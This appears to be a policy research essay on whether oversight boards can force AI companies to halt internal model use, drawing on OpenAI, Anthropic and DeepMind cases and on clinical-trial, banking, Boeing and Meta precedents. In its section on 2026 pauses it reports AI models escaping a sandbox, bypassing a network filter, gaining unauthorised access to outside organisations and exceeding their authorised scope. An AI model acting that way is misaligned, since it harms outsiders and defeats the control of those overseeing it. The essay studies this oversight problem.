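| Statute: 40% chance of a $2 billion penalty | $840 million | Comply | Comply |

Neither the contract, the special shares nor the agreement would secure the more expensive halt alone, but the three together would. A company might therefore obey its board for years, then stop as its models became more useful, even if its rules and leaders stayed the same. To prevent this, the protections would have to grow stronger as halts became more expensive.

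The chance of enforcement matters as much as the size of the penalty. If the attorney general had only a 10 per cent chance of obtaining the order, the expected cost of an override would fall from $440 million to $120 million, and the leaders would ignore even the cheaper halt. An attorney general who never hears about a secret internal use has almost no chance of obtaining the order. The board should therefore be free to report such use to whoever can enforce its order, despite any confidentiality agreement.

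The threat of losing their jobs may influence a company's leaders more than a larger fine would, because shareholders pay the fine but leaders bear the loss of a job personally. Some leaders would obey whatever the penalty, because they agreed with the board or had given their word.

Others would look for a less expensive way to avoid the board's order than openly defying it. Suppose the three combined protections make defiance cost $720 million, but the leaders could persuade friendly directors to replace two board members for $60 million in lost goodwill. Obeying the order would then be worthwhile only if the delay cost less than $60 million. At OpenAI, one such route might be to classify an internal use as something other than a safety and security matter, and at Anthropic, to withhold consent to the trust's choice of seventh director. Increasing the penalty for defiance would achieve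 little until the company closed these routes.

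## How oversight at AI companies has fared under commercial pressure

A board's legal protections matter only when a company's leaders would rather not obey it. A real case therefore tests a board, or any other body with a say over the company's models, only if it meets three conditions:

1. The body and the leaders disagreed about whether to go ahead.
2. Stopping was costly for the company.
3. The outcome is public.

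If the leaders already wanted to stop, the case shows their own judgement but not the oversight body's strength. If the company had little to lose by stopping, its leaders may have given way just to avoid an argument. There is no exact threshold for a serious loss. A missed launch, months of lost research or the departure of key staff would count, while a few days' delay to a minor product would not.

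It also matters whether a case concerned internal use or release. A company that lets a committee postpone a launch may still refuse to let the committee take away a model that researchers depend on.

The public cases are a skewed sample and may make oversight look weaker than it is, because a refusal that everyone obeys seldom makes the news. But a company under criticism has good reason to publicise a refusal it obeyed, and companies have publicised very few.

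### DeepMind's talks with Google

When Google bought DeepMind, a British AI laboratory, in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never publicly named the members, and the board reportedly met only once. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), their ideas included a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. They argued that a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff so in April 2021. A Google review council, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's work instead.

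DeepMind's founders and Google plainly disagreed, and it is public that Google would not create an independent board. Nobody tried to stop a model, so the case can't show whether Google would have obeyed such a board. Google had ordinary commercial reasons to refuse. It was covering DeepMind's losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year and would have given up control of research it was paying for.

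The founders had the most leverage before the sale, when they could still refuse it. Afterwards, they needed the owner's consent for any further independence. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were in a better position in 2025 because OpenAI wanted a restructuring that they could still oppose. People who want a board with real power over internal use will probably get more from a company while it still needs something from them, such as a signature or an investment.

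### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. In a public explanation quoted by Quartz, they said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

The directors had much more evidence than that sentence conveyed, and some of it came out at the Musk trial in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was also a director, confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another (Fortune, 2026). *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he had spent months collecting the evidence. Helen Toner, another director, testified that there was no single cause and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and "his resistance of board oversight" (Click2Houston, 2026).

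Altman was back within five days. The pressure on the directors came from several sides:

- **Employees threatened to leave.** More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter saying that they might move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned.
- **Microsoft gave them somewhere to go.** Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had offered to create an AI project for Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and any employees who left with them. California Insider describes the offer as an attempt to prevent OpenAI's collapse and protect Microsoft's investment.
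- **Investors lobbied for Altman's return.** A planned sale of employees' shares, which reportedly valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was in doubt. This also gave employees a financial reason to sign the letter.

Sutskever himself signed the letter. According to Fortune, he testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman then left the board.

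This case meets all three conditions. The directors and the chief executive were in open conflict, OpenAI might have lost most of its staff if the directors had stood firm, and the outcome is publicly known. Nobody legally overturned the directors' decision. They had the authority to dismiss Altman and used the same authority to bring him back. They gave in because they would otherwise have controlled a company with hardly any staff. A contract or a special class of shares would have made little difference, because such protections stop people from taking a board's powers away, and nobody had to do that to get Altman reinstated.

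OpenAI said in March 2024 that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The case is still relevant because of Toner's testimony about resistance to oversight, since a board that can't trust what executives tell it can't judge how the company uses its models internally either.

A halt to one internal model would disrupt employees less than the loss of their chief executive. They would keep their jobs, colleagues and leader, so a mass resignation seems much less likely. The risk would be greatest just before a share sale or stock market listing, when a long halt could cost thousands of people money.

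The directors also weakened their position by publishing almost none of their reasons. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and a one-sentence accusation they could not check. Before ordering a halt, an oversight board could prepare an explanation that staff are allowed to read. This would not persuade everyone, but it would give engineers who already had doubts about the model reasons they could cite.

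### Two delays and no pushback

Zico Kolter testified in May 2026 that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had formally requested two release delays and met no pushback, which is the best evidence that a company will obey its committee. The SSC had the authority to insist, since OpenAI (2025) had told governments before a summit in Paris that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

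The outcome is therefore known, but not the length of the delay or the importance of the model. A two-day delay to a minor update would be a much smaller commercial sacrifice than a two-month delay to a flagship model. Not For Private Gain still finds the testimony encouraging.

It is also unclear how far the two sides disagreed. Staff presumably thought each model was nearly ready, or there would have been nothing to delay. But executives who accepted a request without argument may have had their own doubts or been glad of the extra time. Kolter was also speaking as a director of an organisation on trial, although he was under oath.

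Complying with two committee requests for delay is only weak evidence that a company would always comply. Suppose one kind of company always obeys its committee, and another obeys only when a delay would do little harm to its business. If four in five requests meet that condition, the second kind would still obey two in a row 64 per cent of the time. An observer who began by thinking the two kinds equally likely should now put the chance of the obedient kind at 61 per cent. If both delays had done substantial harm to the business, the two responses would have ruled out the second kind. OpenAI could therefore make this evidence much stronger by publishing the length of each delay and the reasons for it.

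If committee members expect executives to fight a long delay, they may request a short one or just ask for more data. Kolter said that such requests for data had delayed models many other times. If executives have never resisted a committee's requests, that could be because they respect the committee or because it avoids fights it might lose.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and removed its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

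Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, less careful ones would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. It also said that tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements without government help.

These reasons may be sound, and any oversight board would have to weigh the same risk of falling behind. But the case does not meet the condition of disagreement. The change came from within the company, and no public account describes a body that opposed it. The directors presumably agreed, since they had to approve changes to the previous policy.

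Anthropic's removal of the pledge also shows how a company can avoid an expensive pause without defying anyone. As far as outsiders know, the pledge had never forced Anthropic into such a pause. The company could remove it before any particular model depended on it, and face only criticism. Had Anthropic kept the pledge until a model crossed the line and then carried on regardless, its reputation would have suffered much more. A company could weaken an oversight board in the same way if it can rewrite the board's powers between disputes.

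Anthropic paused some of its work six months later anyway. It announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning for several weeks. So the company was still willing to stop voluntarily, but it had given up an obligation that outsiders could hold it to.

### OpenAI's preparedness team

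OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that senior staff in existing teams took over responsibility for biological and cyber risks, that nobody appeared to have lost a job, and that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing.

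OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team, and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Both seem to agree that senior staff in different fields now share the work, and they mostly disagree about whether that arrangement still counts as a team. Constantin argues that no single team now has a full view of the risks, which would matter to a board that relied on one report covering every risk. OpenAI would answer that its head of safety has that view.

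OpenAI Report Card (2026), a hostile review of the first year after the restructuring, also uses the timing against the company, placing the break-up right before the Hugging Face attack. It counts the team as the fourth safety team OpenAI has dissolved. If the Financial Times has the date right, the break-up came about two weeks after the attack and could not have caused the failures that led to the attack.

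Neither account suggests that the team tried and failed to stop a model. It had no power to stop one, since it supplied evidence to others who advised or decided. The episode is relevant to commercial pressure because a company can change what a board hears about risk by reorganising the people who measure it, even if the board itself stays the same.

### What stopped in 2026

OpenAI halted work several times in 2026, but only some of these halts affected internal use. It suspended employees' access to its long-running model after the model got around its sandbox, and later restored access. In August, when early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the company paused some of its training and evaluation, according to Not For Private Gain.

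A broader pause followed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as its reasons for new safeguards. Axios reported that OpenAI had stopped for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment, and was holding back its largest planned training run.

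That run restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical. OpenAI had not yet written the safeguards that its *Preparedness Framework* requires before development at that level can continue. The company can point to new protections it had introduced by then, but it judged for itself whether they were enough, and the public does not know whether the SSC agreed.

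The September pause restricted internal deployment the most. After an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Inference means running a model that has already been trained. Read literally, the statement meant that researchers could no longer let these models write to the company's code or operate its systems. This is the clearest known case of a frontier developer halting internal use of its models on a large scale.

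At the end of September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called the decision a delay and attributed it to concerns voiced by the company's researchers. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

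A company that withholds a model from customers may still let its staff use it. If GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authority in tests, it could do the same while working on OpenAI's own code, where it would probably have more access than a customer would give it. An oversight board would have had to ask whether staff were still using the model, and for what.

### Who ordered the pauses

OpenAI has attributed these decisions to the company, not to a particular officer or committee. In its November post, OpenAI wrote that "we" were pausing internal training and holding back models when more time was needed to meet its safety standards. It mentioned the Safety Advisory Group and the SSC only as bodies that may review or oversee such decisions.

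Several executives could have given the orders. Employees told The New York Times that Altman was not closely involved in security and that Brockman and the chief information security officer made many of the daily decisions. Brockman said in September that he left choices about research computing to "Mark" and "Jakob", according to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026). He presumably meant Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, who lead OpenAI's research. A pause in training takes computing power away from research teams, so both were probably involved, whoever made the final decision.

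No public account credits the SSC with ordering any of the pauses. If it had ordered one, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to say so, since a committee that had halted the company's best models would be an obvious answer to California's lawsuit, which names the Foundation as a defendant. On 30 November, two weeks after the lawsuit, OpenAI published an essay credited to Altman, Brockman and the company. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that the essay cited the September pause as evidence of caution, but its account of the essay does not mention the committee.

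This is only weak evidence that the SSC played no part. Lawyers may have advised the company to say little about its directors while it is being sued. Committee members may also have asked for a pause in private, or executives may have paused because they expected the committee to demand it. In that last case, the committee would have been effective without giving an order, and no public record would show it. Paul Christiano, who has warned that a catastrophic loss of control could come very soon, joined the committee less than three weeks before the September pause. Executives may have considered how he would react, though nobody has reported that they did.

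It is equally unclear who decided on Anthropic's pause. Under the company's earlier policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have made the decision, but that policy was no longer in force. It is also unclear whether the directors or the trustees knew about the pause before it began.

### Can management stop without a board?

The pauses suggest that executives will sometimes give up speed for safety. OpenAI stopped using its most capable models with tools, apparently without an order from anyone outside management, and says that this hurt it competitively. It published no figure, but the claim is plausible because those models were speeding up its research.

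Altman has also said that he would put safety ahead of shareholders. In Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, he describes telling investors that the company had to make "a decision that is extremely against your financial interest right now". If he means it, a board may add little to what a responsible chief executive would do anyway. A board would also be slower, since executives can stop a training run within minutes and already understand its purpose.

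The order of events suggests that management stops only after the public has seen the harm. Months before the Hugging Face attack, executives told worried employees that testing had to continue quickly to meet release dates. Two weeks before the attack, staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. The large pauses all came afterwards. According to Exame, Brockman said that OpenAI had slowed several runs and made painful changes to its processes because of the attack. Altman called the episode the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy, Mint reports.

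The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes the stronger allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. No court has yet ruled on whether this is true. The Los Angeles Times reports that the company has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to spend more on safeguards.

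Anthropic's pause fits the same pattern. The company announced it a month after disclosing that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

Even sincere executives might behave this way, because publicity changes how much of an accident's cost a company expects to bear. Suppose an evaluation is worth $10 million to a developer and has a 2 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of damage, mostly to outsiders. If the developer expects to pay a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $2 million, so it runs the evaluation. After a public scandal, when prosecutors and journalists are watching, it may expect to pay 60 per cent. Its expected loss is then $12 million, so it doesn't run the evaluation, even though the danger is the same. If attention fades and the expected share falls below half, the developer will start running such evaluations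 again.

The second reading does not fit every case. Kolter's two delays came before the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI had already postponed releases without a public disaster. GPT-6.1 Astra is not known to have harmed anyone outside the company before OpenAI held it back. By September the company was also reacting to a much smaller incident than the one in July, since contacting an outside chatbot is far less serious than breaking into another company.

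The evidence best fits a difference between how OpenAI oversaw releases and how it oversaw internal work. OpenAI routinely reviewed releases even before it had a scandal, and a committee had the authority to delay them. It does not seem to have had anything similar for internal training and testing, where large pauses began only after the attack. An independent board would have been most useful in late June, when stopping one evaluation would have been far less disruptive than halting work on the company's best models three months later.

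Management's willingness to stop may also weaken. OpenAI complains, according to Free Press Journal, that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It wants shared rules requiring developers to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass certain capability levels. Without such rules, each new pause will be harder to defend to investors, particularly after a stock market listing. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also depended on researchers speaking up. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, covered in Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026), may have made some of their colleagues less willing to do so.

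OpenAI's executives appear to disagree with one another. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that Brockman is steering the company towards "a showdown over AI safety". It also reports that in August he told the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that her time at OpenAI was ending after eight months, so he has influence over the commercial side as well. Such a dispute could decide whether OpenAI pauses next time. It would show whether a board could make the company pause only if the SSC took a side and the executives who lost had to accept its decision.

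### What could still become public

Some of the missing facts may appear in the reports on progress towards its mission that OpenAI must publish at least once a year under its agreements with the two attorneys general. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published it. Not For Private Gain had asked the company to say in this report when the SSC had delayed or halted models, how the committee learned of safety incidents, what part it played in the decisions before the Hugging Face attack, and whether it had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

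With full answers, Kolter's two delays could serve as proper tests. If executives had argued for a launch date worth hundreds of millions of dollars and then accepted the committee's refusal, the case would meet all three conditions and be strong evidence for oversight of releases. The agreements do not appear to require this much detail, so a report that covered only grants and scientific progress might still satisfy them.

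Lawsuits have revealed more than voluntary reports. Kolter, Toner and Sutskever all described the work of OpenAI's boards because Musk had sued. California's lawsuit could reveal who decided to continue the evaluation in June and who ordered the later pauses. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI has so far answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Messages to outsiders would not normally show how executives and directors argued with each other. The Federal Trade Commission has also demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to OpenAI Report Card, but the commission may never publish them.

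Of the cases below, only the events of November 2023 meet all three conditions, and they did not concern a model. No oversight body is known to have opposed the company's leaders in any of the cases that affected internal use.

| Case | What it concerned | Did a body and the leaders disagree? | Was stopping costly? | Is the outcome public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's talks with Google, to 2021 | Control of the laboratory | The founders and Google disagreed about creating a body | Nobody ordered a stop | Yes; Google ended the talks |
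| OpenAI's board, November 2023 | The chief executive's job | Yes | Yes; most staff threatened to leave | Yes; the board reversed its decision |
| The SSC's two delays, before May 2026 | Release | Perhaps slightly; Kolter reported no pushback | Unknown | Yes; OpenAI delayed the models |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, February 2026 | Development, including training | No known disagreement | A pause would have been costly, but none was under way | Yes; Anthropic removed the pledge |
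| OpenAI's preparedness team, July 2026 | Risk assessment | No known disagreement | The team had no power to stop a model | Disputed |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Internal use | No known disagreement | Probably not very; few staff had access | Yes; OpenAI restored access |
| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | Training | No known disagreement | Probably | Yes; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
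| Anthropic's pause, August 2026 | Training and evaluation | No known disagreement | Probably | Partly; it lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI's wider pause, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and internal use | No known disagreement | Yes, according to OpenAI | Partly; its full length is unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release | Researchers raised concerns; no board is known to have opposed the leaders | Probably | Yes; OpenAI held the model back |

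## How similar boards have fared in other industries

Almost no public cases exist in which an AI company's leaders and an oversight body disagreed about an expensive halt. Medical researchers, banks and aircraft makers have worked with comparable bodies for longer, and a few technology companies have tried outside boards. Each of these bodies shows how one part of a board's design, such as a fixed stopping rule or a legal mandate, works in practice, though none does the same job as an oversight board for internal deployment.

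### Clinical trials: deciding in advance when to stop

Researchers sometimes have to end a trial early because a treatment is harming patients, or because it works so well that withholding it would be wrong. In many trials they get advice on this from a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians. The trial's sponsor, the company or public body responsible for it, appoints the members. They see interim results for each treatment group, which a commercial sponsor normally does not see.

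*Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)* describes a trial whose steering committee is told only whether the monitoring committee recommends continuing. The people running the trial therefore cannot dispute the interim results or redesign the trial to fit them. By contrast, a board at an AI developer would usually know less about a model than the staff who work with it every day.

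*Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (Ellenberg 2012) describes an arrangement in which one statistician helps to design and manage the trial, while another analyses the interim results and reports to the committee. The reporting statistician may understand the trial less well, but has no part in decisions about its design. A developer could divide its testing staff in a similar way, so that the people who report to the board on a model are not the ones waiting to use it.

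The committee also works from criteria that everyone agreed on before any results came in. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, the plan for a bowel cancer trial, calls for stopping after the first 80 patients if fewer than half of the experimental group complete the planned surgery, or if the rate of major complications in that group is at least 20 per cent higher than in the control group.

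Even a simple rule, such as stopping a trial when the rate of major complications is "20 per cent higher" in the experimental group than in the control group, can be ambiguous. Suppose each group has 40 patients, and 10 in the control group, or 25 per cent, have major complications. If "20 per cent higher" means 20 percentage points, the trial stops when 18 patients in the experimental group have them. If it means a fifth more, the trial stops at 12. At an AI developer, a team that wanted to keep using a model would have reason to choose the more lenient reading of a similar rule.

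Other rules test whether a difference between two groups could be due to chance. *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke* is the plan for a trial of drugs that prevent blood clots, in patients who have had a brain haemorrhage. Its monitoring committee works on the principle that stopping early may require a difference of at least three standard errors in a major outcome. The standard error measures how much a difference typically varies by chance. If shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of two groups of *n* patients have a bad outcome, the difference in standard errors is:

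(*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

With invented results of 20 per cent in one group and 12 per cent in the other, the answer depends on how many patients the researchers have enrolled:

| Patients in each group | Bad outcomes | Difference in standard errors | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 and 12 | 1.6 | Continue |
| 250 | 50 and 30 | 2.5 | Continue |
| 500 | 100 and 60 | 3.5 | Consider stopping |

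Researchers usually call a difference of about two standard errors statistically significant, so the result at 250 patients would count as a finding in a completed trial. Under the stricter rule, the trial continues, and by the time each group reaches 500 patients, the gap between them has grown by 20 bad outcomes.

This drawback is accepted because a committee looks at the data repeatedly. If a treatment makes no difference, a committee that takes five evenly spaced looks still has about a 14 per cent chance of seeing a gap of two standard errors. For a gap of three, the chance is below 1.4 per cent. At three standard errors the number of looks hardly matters, so the RESTART plan sets no fixed schedule of interim analyses.

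Committees treat these rules as guidelines, because an unexpected side effect may change the balance of benefit and risk. Ellenberg argues that they should otherwise apply the rules they agreed to. A committee that would ignore a rule because the effect seemed too large to believe should have asked for a stricter rule at the start. Keeping to agreed rules would also help an AI oversight board whose members were under pressure to explain away a bad test result.

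But an AI developer would struggle to write such a rule. A trial compares similar patients with and without the treatment, whereas a developer has no identical company without the model to compare itself with. Trials also count events that everyone recognises as harm, such as deaths, while a developer's staff may disagree about whether an agent's odd behaviour was an incident.

The worst accidents are also too rare for a board to measure their rate by counting them. If an agent completes 1,000 independent tasks without a serious accident, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the accident rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a company running a million tasks a month would have about 3,000 serious accidents a month. A board would have to base its rules on warning signs instead, and for some of these, such as contact between agents that should be isolated, a single occurrence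 should be enough to trigger a rule.

### Whether sponsors listen

No one seems to have published a figure for how often sponsors follow their committees' recommendations. The charters that set the committees' rules are also hard to obtain. For *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (2025), Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues asked the researchers behind 18 published Covid-19 trials for their committees' charters and received four. They eventually collected 13, including three that had become public through lawsuits.

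All 13 charters made the committee advisory. Only three set a deadline for the sponsor or trial leaders to respond to a recommendation, and only two dealt with disagreements between them and the committee. One of those two provided for an outside arbitrator. The other allowed the committee to disband but barred its members from making their recommendations public. The sample is small and not random, so other trials may have stronger rules.

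In the bowel cancer trial, the steering committee makes the final decision but must notify the research ethics committee whenever it does not follow the monitoring committee's advice. An AI company could adopt a similar rule without giving up any authority, by agreeing to tell a named outsider each time executives override the board.

A dispute over AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine shows that a committee without binding powers can, with an outsider's support, get a company to correct its claims. In March 2021, the company announced that the vaccine had been 79 per cent effective in its American trial. The monitoring committee objected that the company might have used outdated data, and a federal research institute made the objection public within a day. Two days later, AstraZeneca published a figure of 76 per cent. The correction caused the company some embarrassment, but abandoning a vaccine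 would have hurt it much more.

Being appointed by the sponsor can compromise members, as Ellenberg's examples show. The chair of the committee for an important trial of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker later withdrew because of heart risks, had significant financial ties to the manufacturer. Public sponsors can interfere too. During the Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, officials from the federal heart institute attended the committee's meetings, refused to let it discuss recommendations without them and at times pressed it towards particular ones. Some outside experts depended on federal grants for their research, which gave them a reason to give way. The institute later changed its policy to allow private sessions.

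These boards also tend to recruit from a small circle. *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* describes interviews with 22 committee members, many of whom found the selection process somewhat exclusive. Only one had received training specifically for the role. A new AI board would have even fewer experienced candidates to choose from.

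Trials also move much more slowly than internal deployment. The ATHENIAN committee held its first two meetings 29 months apart, because it met only after set numbers of patients had completed the study. If major AI models are released about every 110 days, roughly eight would come out in that time. A drug company that ignores its committee must still convince a regulator that the drug is safe before selling it, whereas an AI developer that ignores its board can keep using the model.

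### Banks: voluntary committees and compulsory ones

The evidence from banks is better suited to statistics. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they scored the strength and independence of a bank's risk management on six points:

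- whether it had a chief risk officer, responsible for risk across the whole business;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives;
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance;
- whether the committee met more often than the average for all the banks.

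They combined these points into one index with a statistical method that sets the weights from the data, so they did not have to decide which mattered most. Their main risk measure was "tail risk", a bank's average share price fall on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7 per cent across the sample.

Banks with higher scores had lower tail risk the following year. When a bank's score was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between scores, its tail risk was 5.4 to 13.2 per cent lower, depending on the statistical model. For the average bank, that would mean a fall of about 4.1 to 4.4 per cent on its worst days instead of 4.7. Banks that scored well before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

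Having a chief risk officer cannot explain much of this, because every bank in the sample had one by 2008. Over the whole period, the officer was among the five highest-paid executives in only about a fifth of the yearly observations. In 69 per cent of all yearly observations, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance.

It is harder to show that strong risk management caused the lower risk. A cautious bank might both avoid dangerous investments and hire a powerful risk officer, in which case the officer may have changed little. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs that banks' risk cultures are fixed in this way, since the banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their controls more than other banks afterwards.

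The link with lower tail risk held when each bank was compared with itself over time, which removes the effect of any unchanging culture. But a bank could have become more cautious in the same year that it improved its controls. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000. Higher predicted scores were also associated with lower tail risk.

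That test works only if changes at similar banks affected a bank's later risk solely through its own controls. A 1999 law that loosened restrictions on banks' activities may have broken this condition by affecting large and small banks differently. Ellul and Yerramilli think both explanations matter in practice and are very hard to separate.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a cleaner test. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied. To test the effect of committees, it also compared affected banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it that had no committee.

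*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), the researchers' summary of their own study, reports no evidence that either of the Dodd-Frank requirements they examined reduced risk. Risk was significantly lower in 3 per cent of their 120 statistical specifications, significantly higher in 14 per cent, and not significantly different in the other 83 per cent.

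*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) also found no reduction in risk at banks that the law had forced to create a committee. Banks that had set one up voluntarily before the Act had lower risk by some measures, particularly when members had more expertise in risk. These banks had lower tail risk but more volatile share prices overall. Because they had chosen to have a committee, the committee again may not have caused the difference.

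Interviews with the chairs of risk committees suggested that the committees monitored management actively, although chairs have an obvious reason to say so. Interviewees rated how often they disagreed with management about risk policy at an average of 1.7 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5. They estimated that regulatory matters took up about half of their meeting time, which left less time for risks that no regulator had asked about.

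The White House Accord's committee of directors resembles the committees Dodd-Frank required more than those banks created voluntarily, at least for signatories that would not otherwise have created one. The bank studies give little reason to expect much from such a committee unless its members understand the risks. The studies do not test the effect of a power to halt activities, because the bank committees oversaw management's risk policies and did not approve individual trades.

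Share prices also provide a daily measure of danger in banking, but they are a poor guide to the danger from AI because they reflect investors' expected losses rather than harm to outsiders. The attack on Hugging Face could have done much more harm to other companies without noticeably changing OpenAI's value. Bank committees work alongside supervisors who can inspect records and order changes, and they use established methods for measuring risk. By contrast, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes standards and evaluation methods for frontier AI as still at an early stage.

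### Boeing: a committee without the right records

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety, and in September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let the main claims proceed. A court assumes at that stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the directors were liable. But the allegations drew on internal board records that the shareholders had obtained.

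According to the ruling, no committee of Boeing's board was directly responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk but focused on finance. Directors did not set aside regular time to discuss safety, and management had no set procedure for reporting safety problems to them. The judge did not accept that complying with the aviation regulator's rules could replace the directors' own oversight. The case was settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, with no admission of wrongdoing.

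The ruling matters for AI developers incorporated in Delaware because it shows that directors can face claims if they make no real effort to monitor a danger central to the business. Unsafe internal use of a frontier model might count as such a danger, though that remains untested. The law requires only that directors try in good faith to set up a reporting system and respond to serious warnings, and they are not liable merely because the system works badly.

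Boeing's board created an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers had opened the panel at Boeing's factory to allow a repair, and the company could not produce a record of the work.

Directors could hardly have asked about work that nobody had recorded, so the committee's right to receive safety reports was less useful than a rule stopping aircraft from leaving the factory with undocumented work. Similarly, a board at an AI developer could hardly ask about new permissions an engineer had given a model if the access system kept no record of them.

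Boeing's case shows that practices on the factory floor can stay unchanged for years after directors are given responsibility for safety. The committee may still have prevented other accidents, but there is no way to observe how Boeing would have fared without it.

The day after the accident, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded about 171 aircraft of the same type, and it later limited Boeing's production. Airlines and passengers could see the hole in the aircraft, and public investigators examined it. If an internal AI model damages its company's own code, outsiders may never learn of it, and no American agency has a comparable routine power to suspend the model's use.

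### Outside boards at technology companies

Meta's Oversight Board has secure funding and can make binding decisions, but only about individual pieces of content. It can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to but need not adopt. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful content and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and departing from its regular procedure.

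An AI developer could split authority in the same way, with the board ruling on each model and executives controlling the safety framework that defines unacceptable risk. If the board refused several models under one threshold, executives could raise the threshold and resubmit them. A board with power over individual uses therefore also needs a say in the rules it applies.

Meta's Oversight Board gets many of its cases from users who object to how the company handled a post. An internal model's only users are employees, and outsiders do not know what there is to appeal against. The board can normally take up to 90 days to decide a case, which would be far too slow for a model already in use on a company's systems.

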